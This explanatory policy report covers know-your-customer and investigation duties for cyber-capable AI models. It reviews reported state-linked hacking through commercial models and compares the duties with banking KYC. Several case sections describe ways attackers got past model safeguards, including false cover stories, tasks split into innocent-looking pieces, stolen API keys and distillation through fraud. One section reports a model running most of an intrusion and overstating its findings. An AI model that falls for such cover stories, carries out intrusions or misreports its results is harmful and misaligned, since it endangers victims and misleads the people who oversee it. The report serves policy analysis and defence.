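# Know-Your-Customer and Investigation Requirements for Developers of Cyber-Capable AI Models

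## What know-your-customer and investigation duties are

Know-your-customer (KYC) requirements oblige a business to establish who its customers are, and often who owns them and what they want the service for, both before and while serving them. The banking sector developed the practice to catch financial crime. In the past few years, researchers and governments have proposed extending it to cyber-capable AI models, which can substantially help someone find or exploit software flaws or run an intrusion. A companion proposal, the investigation duty, would require companies to look into signs of misuse, act on what they find and, in some versions, report it to government.

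Suppose a company sells access to a model that can find flaws in servers, and an account asks the model to list the weak points in the software a hospital uses to exchange patient records. The request may come from the hospital's security team, which wants to repair them, or from an intelligence service that wants to break in. The request and a good answer to it could be worded identically in both cases. The company has an email address, a payment method and some text to judge by, and an intelligence service can supply all of those. Hackers linked to four governments have already used advanced AI agents in their operations, according to *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a US House subcommittee by the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of six large AI companies.

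The checks are meant to protect national security by keeping state-linked hackers, those a government directs, employs or tolerates, from using commercial models against other countries' networks. Many advocates also want defenders to have the strongest tools first, a policy the think tank IAPS calls "differential access" in *Asymmetry by Design*.

The main objection is that these duties burden the people who comply, who have to hand over identity documents, wait for approval and give up some privacy. On this view, a state's hackers will borrow the identity of someone who would pass the checks, buy from a provider in another country or run a model that needs no account.

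### Why attackers and defenders need the same ability

A cyber ability is called dual-use when it serves both attack and defense. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives the example of finding flaws, which people must do before they can either patch or exploit them. Defenders also often write a working attack to prove that a flaw matters, and penetration testers break into systems with the owner's consent.

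Legitimate security work differs from an attack mostly in whether the person has permission, which the text of a request can't establish. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". This request could begin a responsible repair or a break-in, depending on whether the code is really the user's, and OpenAI can't confirm that from the conversation. OpenAI's rules for approved security users face the same difficulty, because OpenAI defines cyber abuse to include dual-use work done "without proper authorization", which also depends on facts outside the chat.

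*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the fullest account of why this defeats ordinary safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look harmful. Both judge the user's situation from what the user types, which may be a lie. As a result, they turn away some legitimate users and let through some harmful requests, including those of attackers who split a plainly malicious task into questions that each look innocent. Wybitul proposes that the system refuse ambiguous requests by default and unlock them, category by category, for users who have proved something about themselves that is hard to fake, such as a legal identity or a professional certificate.

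How much verification burdens honest users depends on when the developer requires it. If the developer asks for proof only where it would otherwise have refused, honest users lose nothing and some gain access. If it also wants to stop attackers who split up their tasks, it has to demand proof for requests it used to answer freely, which burdens every honest user who makes such requests. In Wybitul's example, pathogen biology, even a crude system that required verification for every related question would affect an estimated 0.85% of queries. That figure probably does not carry over to software, because people use models for programming constantly and debugging a program is hard to distinguish from hunting for a security flaw in it.

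A developer that does not verify users can restrict a capable model to a small group or release it widely with the dangerous abilities blocked. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes drawbacks to both. A closed model lowers the risk of misuse, but its benefit to defenders is narrow and depends on whom the vendor favours. A widely available model speeds up defenders but also makes experiments cheaper for attackers. Verification is meant to offer a middle option by giving more access to users who pass a check. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still called schemes that would require credentials for dual-use abilities "hypothetical". OpenAI and Anthropic now both run trusted access programs, which give vetted users cyber abilities that ordinary accounts do not get.

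### How customers reach a model, and when there is no customer

Most people reach a commercial model through an account on the developer's own site or app. Businesses more often use the programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests directly, so one paying customer may serve thousands of people who have no direct contact with the developer. Cloud resellers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer other companies' models alongside their own services, and some third-party products have a model built in. In every case, the model stays on servers that the developer or a partner controls, so one of them can ask for a user's name, keep a log and cut the user off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes making those three powers a condition of access to the most capable systems.

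How much a developer can check depends on how the customer reaches the model. Anthropic's trusted access scheme, the *Cyber Verification Program*, requires by default that a human can review the warnings raised by its automated monitors. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support such review, so for now the scheme is open there only to organisations with an exemption from data retention. Intermediaries also make checking harder, because they hide the person using the model. OpenAI forbids approved users of its program from reselling access or building it into products for outsiders. Anthropic allows security firms to serve clients after a separate approval, but it does not yet accept applications for products in which the client can prompt the model.

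An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so the developer has no customer to check. The developer does not learn who runs the model or for what purpose, has no record of the requests, and cannot take back downloaded copies. OpenAI expected in February 2026 that there would "soon be many cyber-capable models", including open-weight ones.

Weak account checks can also lead to more such models. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, transfers the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole warned that when someone releases the copy openly, malicious users of every kind can use those abilities without interruption. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the AI laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million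 exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual on any single account.

Even when a model's weights are open, its user may still be a cloud company's customer, because large models need expensive chips that users can rent. But the cloud company knows that customer mainly through billing records and measurements of how hard the machines are working. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), it typically cannot, by design, keep or inspect some of the more detailed information about a customer's computing. A government agency with its own data centre does not have to satisfy a cloud company.

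### The two meanings of vetting

Writers on this subject use "vetting" to mean checking either the companies that build AI models or the people who use them. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, says that cloud providers could check developers and developers could check users. Governments can also check developers directly, and resellers can check users.

| Who checks | Whom they check | When | What they learn |
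|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Developer | When the developer rents large amounts of computing power, and for as long as it rents | Legal identity and quantity of computing; little about what the model will be able to do |
| Government | Developer | Before the developer builds or offers a model, and again at renewal | Name, contacts and owners; nothing about the users |
| Developer | Customer | At sign-up, on a request for stronger abilities, or after a warning | Identity, stated purpose and the requests themselves |
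| Reseller | Customer | When the customer opens an account with the reseller | Billing identity and volume of use; the developer may see only the reseller |

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) gives the most detailed plan for the cloud version. It proposes that the US government set a threshold for the total computing operations a customer uses, which providers can calculate from the chip-hours they already bill. For customers above the threshold, providers would verify identity, watch for fraud, keep records and report anyone who fits a high-risk profile specified by the government. One warning sign, according to BlueDot, is a developer using far more computing power than its declared project needs. Egan and Heim prefer this scheme to controls on chip sales because a provider can switch off rented computing at any moment,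 whereas an exported chip can't be recovered.

Their scheme covers only the building of models, so it would not help with the hospital's server once a model is on sale. It also has a geographical gap, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) identified in a US government rule drafted for cloud companies. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin described that rule as a strict KYC regime in *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud*. CSET's *Comment on BIS request for comment* points out that a duty on American providers alone does not reach foreign ones and gives developers, honest or not, a reason to move to them.

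New York requires direct registration. The State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) provision bars large developers of the most advanced models from developing, deploying or operating one in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. They must renew the statement every two years and whenever ownership of the model changes. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement gives the company's identity and contact details, and its owners if it is privately or closely held. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

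For now, developers mostly check customers themselves, even when a reseller makes the sale. For example, if a company buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft and wants fewer cyber restrictions, it links its cloud account to an Anthropic account and applies to Anthropic.

A good result on one kind of vetting is very weak evidence about the other. A properly registered developer with famous investors can unknowingly serve an intelligence service. Even the most careful customer checks at one company do nothing about another company that is a front for a government.

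### The chain of steps

BlueDot's outline of customer checks starts with verifying identity and ends with filing a report with law enforcement. A complete regime also needs a step beforehand to decide who must follow the rules, and a step afterward to impose some consequence. With these two additions there are seven steps, and each has its own blind spot.

1. **Decide coverage.** The computing power that went into a model is the easiest thing to measure and an unreliable guide to danger. Tests of ability come closer, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, but are harder to run, and neither measure tells a regulator who will use the model.

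2. **Identify.** A passport scan or a business registration ties an account to a name, though not to whoever stands behind the name. Since July 2026 Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to ask some users with flagged accounts for government identification and a selfie, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). A selfie is no help with another of the company's rules, in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, which bars firms more than half owned by companies based in places such as China. For that it has to find the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer.

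3. **Assess purpose.** An application form can bring out an employer, a project and a client's written permission for a test. A well-prepared false story will look much the same.

4. **Monitor.** Classifiers and logs can pick up patterns over many requests that no single request would give away. They do not show whether the owner of the target agreed, or what the same person is doing on a competitor's model.

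5. **Investigate.** Analysts can connect accounts and piece together an operation, within one company's records. Developers lack a full view of the threats, as IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* argues, while the government holds classified intelligence that could fill in the rest.

6. **Report.** An agency that hears from several companies may recognise a campaign that each of them saw only in part, but it hears only about what they noticed. It also matters what the report is about. The bill covered in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) would have developers report dangerous capabilities of their models. A bank's suspicious activity report, the usual precedent, concerns a transaction and the customer behind it.

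7. **Penalise.** A developer can close an account, a cloud provider can suspend service, and a government can fine a company that did not look. Closing an account does not tell anyone whether its owner has given up or has already opened another.

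## The state-linked hacking that the checks are meant to stop

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed the accounts of five state-affiliated hacking groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used OpenAI's models to research targets, translate technical papers, fix code and draft phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or installing malware. Microsoft said at the time that it had seen no significant attack that relied on the models.

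By September 2025, hackers were having a model carry out most of an intrusion. Hackers still use models this way, and also for smaller tasks such as writing phishing emails, which give a developer much less to notice. An intrusion run through a model can generate thousands of requests, while a phishing group may need only a polite email in Japanese.

### Groups that used models as assistants

The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a set of ChatGPT accounts whose Chinese-speaking operators wrote phishing emails in several languages and worked on malware. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI matched the accounts to hackers already tracked by the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity. Phishing messages had reportedly come from the email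 address used to register at least one of the accounts. The operators were competent but unsophisticated. They discussed in detail how to encrypt their malware's traffic, but then used a single fixed key. OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT had made them somewhat more efficient but had given them no new offensive ability.

Another set of accounts, which worked in Korean, overlapped with a campaign that the security firm Trellix had tied to phishing against South Korean diplomatic missions. Each account seemed to have one narrow job, and many were active during the same short periods. The language, working hours and themes were consistent with North Korea, where OpenAI blocks access, but the company said it could not independently attribute the accounts to the country. It did not say when either set of accounts was opened, so it is unclear how long they had run.

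In both cases the models refused openly malicious requests, and the operators mostly asked for pieces of code or text that an ordinary programmer might want.

Google's model Gemini drew similar users. In 2025 Google found hackers posing as students to get around its safeguards. An Iranian group that Google calls MUDDYCOAST claimed to be finishing university projects or writing papers on cyber security, and got help with custom malware, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*. The group then asked about a script that still contained its control servers' addresses and its encryption keys, which enabled a wider disruption of its campaign. Another group, based in China, used Gemini several days a week to fix its code and research particular kinds of bug, as The Record reported.

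### The operation that ran through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude models write and run software, inside its own framework, which broke each attack into small tasks and distributed them among many copies of the model.

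A human operator chose each target. Claude surveyed the target's systems, often working on several organisations at once, looked for weaknesses and tested whether they were real. It wrote up its findings, and the operator decided whether to break in. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and other credentials, worked out which systems they opened and moved further into the network, with the operator approving access to the most sensitive parts. Claude then searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value, and the operator approved what to take. Claude kept records throughout. Anthropic saw signs that the group handed its access to other teams for longer-term use. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human spent two to ten minutes on review.

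Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, though people still made the most important decisions. It based the estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. The estimate may be somewhat high, because Anthropic's logs would not include any work the group did without Claude.

The operators got past the model's training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms running defensive tests. Each small task also looked ordinary on its own. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity and spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and authorities. It did not say when the operation began, so outsiders can't tell whether detection took days or months.

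Several outside researchers were sceptical. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses, that let other defenders look for the same intruder. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much more cooperation out of the models than everyone else does. Other critics pointed to the low success rate and the familiar tools.

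Anthropic's own evidence supports some of these doubts. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools, and Claude frequently overstated its results, reporting credentials that did not work and "discoveries" that were already public. Anthropic called this overstatement an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But the doubts are mostly about how much the AI achieved. For customer checks, it matters more that the group had accounts and that its cover story worked for a while.

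### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This time the report includes indicators of compromise for several of the hacking cases.

The clearest state case is a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom Western governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly ministries, military bodies, embassies and drone companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It stole emails from at least eight organisations, a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

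The group used AI at every stage, but the most worrying use was in maintaining its malware. AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's tools and, if so, rebuilt the tools until they went undetected. Defenders have been able to slow attackers down by publishing new detections, and Anthropic thinks this method could remove that advantage.

The same group compromised at least three companies that run guest wifi for hotels to reach particular guests, including Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. Microsoft had published a report on that technique in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch, so this part of the case has a source other than Anthropic, whose model the hackers used. Anthropic does not explain how the group got its accounts, how long it had held them or what first exposed it.

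GTG-10007 is harder to classify. Anthropic traced it to Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, two of them undergraduates at a university in the same province. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group targeted about fifty organisations, broke into an education company and a retailer, and obtained citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also ran AI agents around the clock to look for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, and one of these efforts produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says that some of its collection matched the priorities of state intelligence, but it doesn't name a government employer. The operators also focused their hands-on intrusions on victims in China. They could be contractors,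 recruits in training or students who hoped to sell what they found.

Other hackers used stolen API keys, which programs present in place of a password, instead of their own accounts. A French-speaking political activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks. Anthropic doesn't tie either to a government, but a state's hackers could easily do the same. Their requests would then appear under the name of the key's owner, who may have passed every check.

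Anthropic found that only one of the misuse cases, an instance of illicit distillation, involved Claude Fable or its Mythos-class models, which are its most capable. The rest used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The distillation case appears to be that of Zhipu, a Chinese developer that tried to extract Fable's hacking ability. Zhipu gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results, and moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards to be weaker.

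This is encouraging, but the cause is unclear. Anthropic credits Fable's cyber safeguards. However, Fable also came out partway through the period, which gave hackers less time to misuse it, and Anthropic can only report the misuse it found. The Mythos models were not available to the general public, so their clean record is probably the closest thing so far to evidence that restricting customers works. At least one outsider, a Russian-speaking criminal, tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a pre-release Claude model, including attacks on AI vendors, and failed each time.

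### The newest reports from Google and OpenAI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified what it believes is the first AI-developed zero-day exploit held by hackers. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The hackers were criminals who planned to use it on a mass scale.

Six months later the same analysts described an attack that ran without human intervention. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the hackers used a system called exploit_agent, and that such tools are fast but easier to detect. One framework exploited flaws that already had patches, according to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. Exploiting such flaws is less technically impressive than exploiting a zero-day, but many organisations are slow to patch.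 Google identified the attackers by their language, which does not establish that they work for a government.

State-linked hacking is getting harder to distinguish from other hacking. Skilled work used to suggest that a government was paying for it. Anthropic now says that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation, and *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a similar warning from Google. A duty that applied only to state-linked customers would therefore be difficult to follow, since a developer may see serious hacking well before it can guess who ordered it.

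OpenAI's latest reports are mostly about misuse other than state-linked hacking. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, which had begun by the first week of July. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published a week later, describes Russian and Iranian propaganda that used fake journalists and a think tank.

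*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a June report by OpenAI on propaganda, is more useful for judging customer checks because it shows how a state can act through a company. The operators of one set of accounts probably worked for a private Chinese technology firm with provincial governments as clients. OpenAI does not allow access from China, so they reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

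### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They wrote that the most advanced models would transform both attack and defense, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They also said adversaries were already using AI to move faster.

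The statement cites no incidents, test results or figures. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the concern to the models' ability to find and exploit flaws "at unprecedented speed and scale", also without giving data. The agencies may well have classified evidence, but the public has to take the warning largely on their authority. Their forecast has held up fairly well, given what Google reported in November.

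The agencies asked leaders of organisations that could be attacked to patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, limit access and prepare for breaches. Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) followed two days later with a call to organisations across Canada. In the joint statement, the agencies do not ask AI developers to vet their customers. Advocates of KYC rules can cite the statement to support the case for urgency, but they need other grounds for the rules themselves.

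### Which check would have caught which case

The table below compares three checks. An identity check at sign-up involves a government document and perhaps a selfie. An ownership check is a search for the people who control a company that holds an account. Monitoring covers requests made after the customer has access. The two middle columns contain judgments, because developers have published very little about how these hackers obtained their accounts.

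| Case | Identity check at sign-up | Ownership check | Later monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five state-affiliated groups, 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, as the companies tracked known groups |
| Chinese-speaking phishing accounts, 2025 | Possibly, since one sign-up email was reportedly also a phishing address | Probably not; no sign of a company | Yes, and outside firms' reports helped identify the group |
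| Korean-language accounts, 2025 | Possibly, unless the operators borrowed identities | Probably not; no sign of a company | Yes, and an outside firm's report helped identify the group |
| Iranian group posing as students, 2025 | Possibly, if the check covered student status | No; the cover story involved no company | Yes, after the group exposed its own servers |
| Chinese operation through Claude Code (GTG-1002), 2025 | Only if it tested the claimed employer | Possibly, if a front company held the accounts | Yes, but after several intrusions |
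| Russian espionage group (GTG-20006), 2026 | Probably not; an intelligence service can supply documents | Unclear | Yes, but after large thefts |
| Changsha group (GTG-10007), 2026 | Possibly, since real documents would have shown a barred country | Probably not; the known operators included students | Yes, but after thefts |
| Criminals and activist using stolen keys, 2026 | No; the keys belonged to real customers | No, for the same reason | Yes, after weeks of use |

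Identity checks look most promising against people who are careless or junior. The Changsha students would have needed someone else's passport to pass one. That is only a modest obstacle for a government, which can issue passports or pay people to lend theirs. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes job-application fraud that resembled North Korean schemes and may have involved hired contractors, including some in the United States. Such a contractor could present a genuine identity document that matches their face.

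The easiest improvement might be to compare sign-up details with what security firms already know. This could have caught the reused phishing address if it was known to be bad when the account opened, or if the developer checked again later.

Judging from what the companies have published, ownership checks do little in these hacking cases. They would help most against a front company, such as the one that Anthropic says MiniMax set up to resell access to American models. Contractors are harder to identify because the government may be a client rather than an owner. The private firm in OpenAI's June 2026 case could have been owned entirely by private individuals, and a developer would have had to ask whom it worked for to discover the government connection.

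Monitoring has a "yes" in every row because the table includes only cases that a company noticed, which makes monitoring look better than it is. The table can also make sign-up checks look worse than they are, because it leaves out any hacker who gave up when the site asked for a passport. It does show that monitoring often worked late. GTG-1002 had broken into several organisations before Anthropic stopped it, and GTG-20006 had already taken hundreds of gigabytes of data.

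### What the published cases leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell the models. They have the logs, and nobody else can easily check their attributions. They also have some interest in what they report, because such reports can make them look vigilant and their models look powerful. Google is in a slightly better position than the others because its analysts also draw on investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business, which examines break-ins from the victim's side.

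Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it has found, so they can't be used to estimate how common state misuse is or whether it is rising. Companies' own systems did not find every case. Anthropic discovered a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence.

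Each company also sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own service. The February edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that hackers and propagandists may use different models at different points in their work. Investigators then get "just a glimpse" of the operation, as OpenAI's Ben Nimmo put it in Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). If a group runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer sees that part of the operation.

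No one knows how much AI use by hackers goes undetected. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. He is well placed to judge, but this is an assumption, and the companies' reports contain no count that could confirm it.

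## What customer checks have achieved in banking

Banks have had to check their customers for decades, so they offer the longest record of what such checks can do. In the United States, this requirement comes from the Bank Secrecy Act, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) administers. Most other countries have similar rules because more than 180 have committed to the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering.

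### One account, from opening to report

Suppose a man named Paul Stern wants to move the proceeds of a fraud anonymously. He controls a Delaware shell company (a company with no real business) called Marlow Trading LLC. Its hired manager, Dana Reed, asks a bank for an account.

The bank begins with its customer identification program. Before it opens an account, it must obtain the customer's name, address and identification number, and a date of birth if the customer is a person, according to the rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Marlow can easily meet this requirement because it is a real company with a real tax number.

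The bank then has to identify the beneficial owners. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) defines these as everyone who owns at least 25% of the company, directly or through other companies, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. The bank therefore collects between one and five names, each with a date of birth, an address and a Social Security or passport number. Indirect stakes are calculated by multiplication, so if Stern's cousin owns half of a holding company that owns 60% of Marlow, he has 30% of Marlow and Reed must name him. If he owned only 40% of the holding company, he would have 24% of Marlow and Reed would not have to name him. If five people each held 20% of Marlow, the bank would have to record only Reed.

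The cousin holds the shares for Stern. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners, explains that ownership through any "understanding" or "arrangement" counts, so Marlow should name Stern. But the bank gets its information from Reed. FinCEN lets the bank rely on her answer unless it knows something that would reasonably cast doubt on that answer, and does not require the bank to investigate the ownership structure. The bank must verify the cousin's identity, for which a photocopy of his driving licence may be enough, so it ends up with a valid document for the cousin rather than for Stern.

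The bank also asks what the account is for. Reed says Marlow imports furniture and expects to receive about $40,000 a month. The answers form a customer risk profile, a baseline for judging the customer's later activity, according to the Federal Register's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016). The profile may include a risk rating, but the rule does not require one. A cautious bank might rate a new importer with a holding company as higher risk and apply enhanced due diligence, for example by asking for supplier contracts and reviewing the account more often. US rules explicitly require enhanced due diligence only for certain accounts, such as private banking for wealthy foreigners, and otherwise leave much of the decision to the bank.

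In its fourth month, Marlow receives $900,000 from eleven unrelated people and sends nearly all of it abroad within a day. The bank's monitoring software raises an alert, and an analyst finds no sign of any furniture. The analyst can ask Reed to explain the payments. Regulators confirmed in September 2026 that banks may ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds, as Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports.

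If the explanation is poor, the bank must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN. It has 30 days from when it first detected the facts, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect. It must not tell Reed about the report or reveal anything that would disclose its existence. This ban is usually called the rule against tipping off. Federal law protects the bank if Marlow sues over the report.

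Filing the report does not freeze the account, and by this time the money has gone. The report doesn't include Stern's name, but it does list Reed, the cousin, the eleven senders and the foreign bank that received the money, so an investigator has several people to question.

### Researchers posing as risky clients

The best evidence on whether firms carry out such checks comes from a series of field experiments. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 emails to firms that set up and sell companies, reaching 3,773 firms in 182 countries. The emails came from 21 invented consultants who wanted a company for tax, liability and confidentiality reasons. The consultants always asked what the company would cost and, in nearly all versions of the email, which identity documents the firm would need.

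The researchers randomly varied the details of the emails. In the baseline email, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In one risky version, the consultant came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. In another, the consultant was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, a combination that is a warning sign for terrorist financing under international guidelines. Other versions mentioned the identification rules, threatened penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality. The researchers stopped before buying anything.

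In 48% of replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, which the researchers defined as a certified copy of a government photo ID. In 22%, the firm asked for no identification at all. Many firms never replied, so the researchers also calculated the average number of firms a customer would have to approach to get one offer of a company with no ID required. This measure counts a non-reply as a successful check, which is generous to the firms, since about nine in ten of those that never answered also ignored a harmless follow-up question.

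| Version of the email | Approaches needed, international sample | Approaches needed, US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11.5 | 9 |
| Corruption risk | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Terrorist-financing risk | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Mention of the identification rules | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| Mention of penalties | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Offer of extra money | 16.6 | Not tested |

Firms treated the apparently corrupt official almost exactly like the Norwegian. They were more wary of the apparent terrorist financier, but sending 18 emails is still little work. Telling firms about the rules made little difference, which suggests that ignorance of the rules was not the problem. The threat of penalties had a statistically significant effect only in the US, where the email named the Internal Revenue Service, which American firms have reason to fear. Offering extra money did not make firms more likely to provide a company without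 ID, but it reduced the share of approaches in which they asked for certified documents from 18.9% to 14.2%.

The firm's location mattered more than the customer's apparent risk. A customer had to make about 25 approaches in tax havens to be offered an untraceable company, and fewer than 8 in rich countries. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered one. Findley and colleagues note that several countries that regulate these firms had near-perfect records, while the United States did not regulate them. Of 1,722 firms in the American sample, only 10 asked for certified identification. The American result therefore mostly shows how businesses behave when their own country does not enforce an international standard.

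FATF inspects countries and grades how well each complies with its standards, but these grades were a poor guide to whether firms asked customers for ID. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared the grades with the behavior of 1,639 firms. Grades on the standard about finding a company's real owner explained less than 4% of the variation in whether firms asked for ID, and grades on two standards about checking customers explained almost none.

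The same researchers also tested banks, which are supervised far more closely than company-formation firms. They set up 12 real shell companies and asked about 5,000 banks for accounts, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Some companies came from places associated with terrorism or corruption, and others from Australia and New Zealand. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, if they did so at all. The amount of money on offer made no difference either. The researchers suggest that banks follow habits and standard procedures more than they weigh each case. About a third of the replies that asked for documents did not say that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner, so papers for someone like Dana Reed would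 have been enough.

These experiments measured replies to emails. A bank that answered carelessly might still have asked harder questions before it opened an account, so the results probably overstate how easily a criminal could have opened one.

Stricter laws do not seem to have helped much. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) repeated the shell-company test in 2020 and 2021, after a decade in which many countries had tightened their rules. The share of approaches that led to an offer with no ID rose from 8.7% to 10%. The second test used a different pool of firms, so the small increase may not be meaningful, but the results show little sign of improvement. The paper also quotes the then FATF president, who said that most banks and supervisors took "a basic tick-box approach" and did not focus on the real risks.

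### Whether the system reduces crime

A bank can follow every rule without hindering criminals, and *Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) argues that this is roughly what has happened worldwide. The central figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), are that authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, or 0.1%, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, a hundred times the amount intercepted. In an article for interest.co.nz, Pol also cites a 2011 United Nations estimate that put the success rate at 0.2%.

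Pol's conclusion holds under other estimates of the total amount of criminal money, which critics can fairly call a guess. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) cites a UN estimate that criminals launder between $800 billion and $2 trillion a year. If authorities seize $3 billion, that is less than 0.4% of even the lower figure.

A better reply is that seizures are the wrong thing to count. The figures leave out thieves who give up because the money would be too hard to spend, and the fees that criminals pay to launderers and stand-ins, which make crime less profitable. Banks' records can also help convict people whose money is never found. Pol accepts part of this. An earlier paper, *Uncomfortable truths?*, calls the share of funds seized an "interim proxy" for effectiveness, and the 2020 paper warns that the data are poorly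 validated. However, nobody has produced a good estimate of how much crime the system deters, so its defenders can't show that the effect is large. After trying several ways of measuring performance, Judge and Kashyap (2024) similarly conclude in *Anti-Money Laundering* that the system is expensive and seems far from effective, though its effects are hard to measure.

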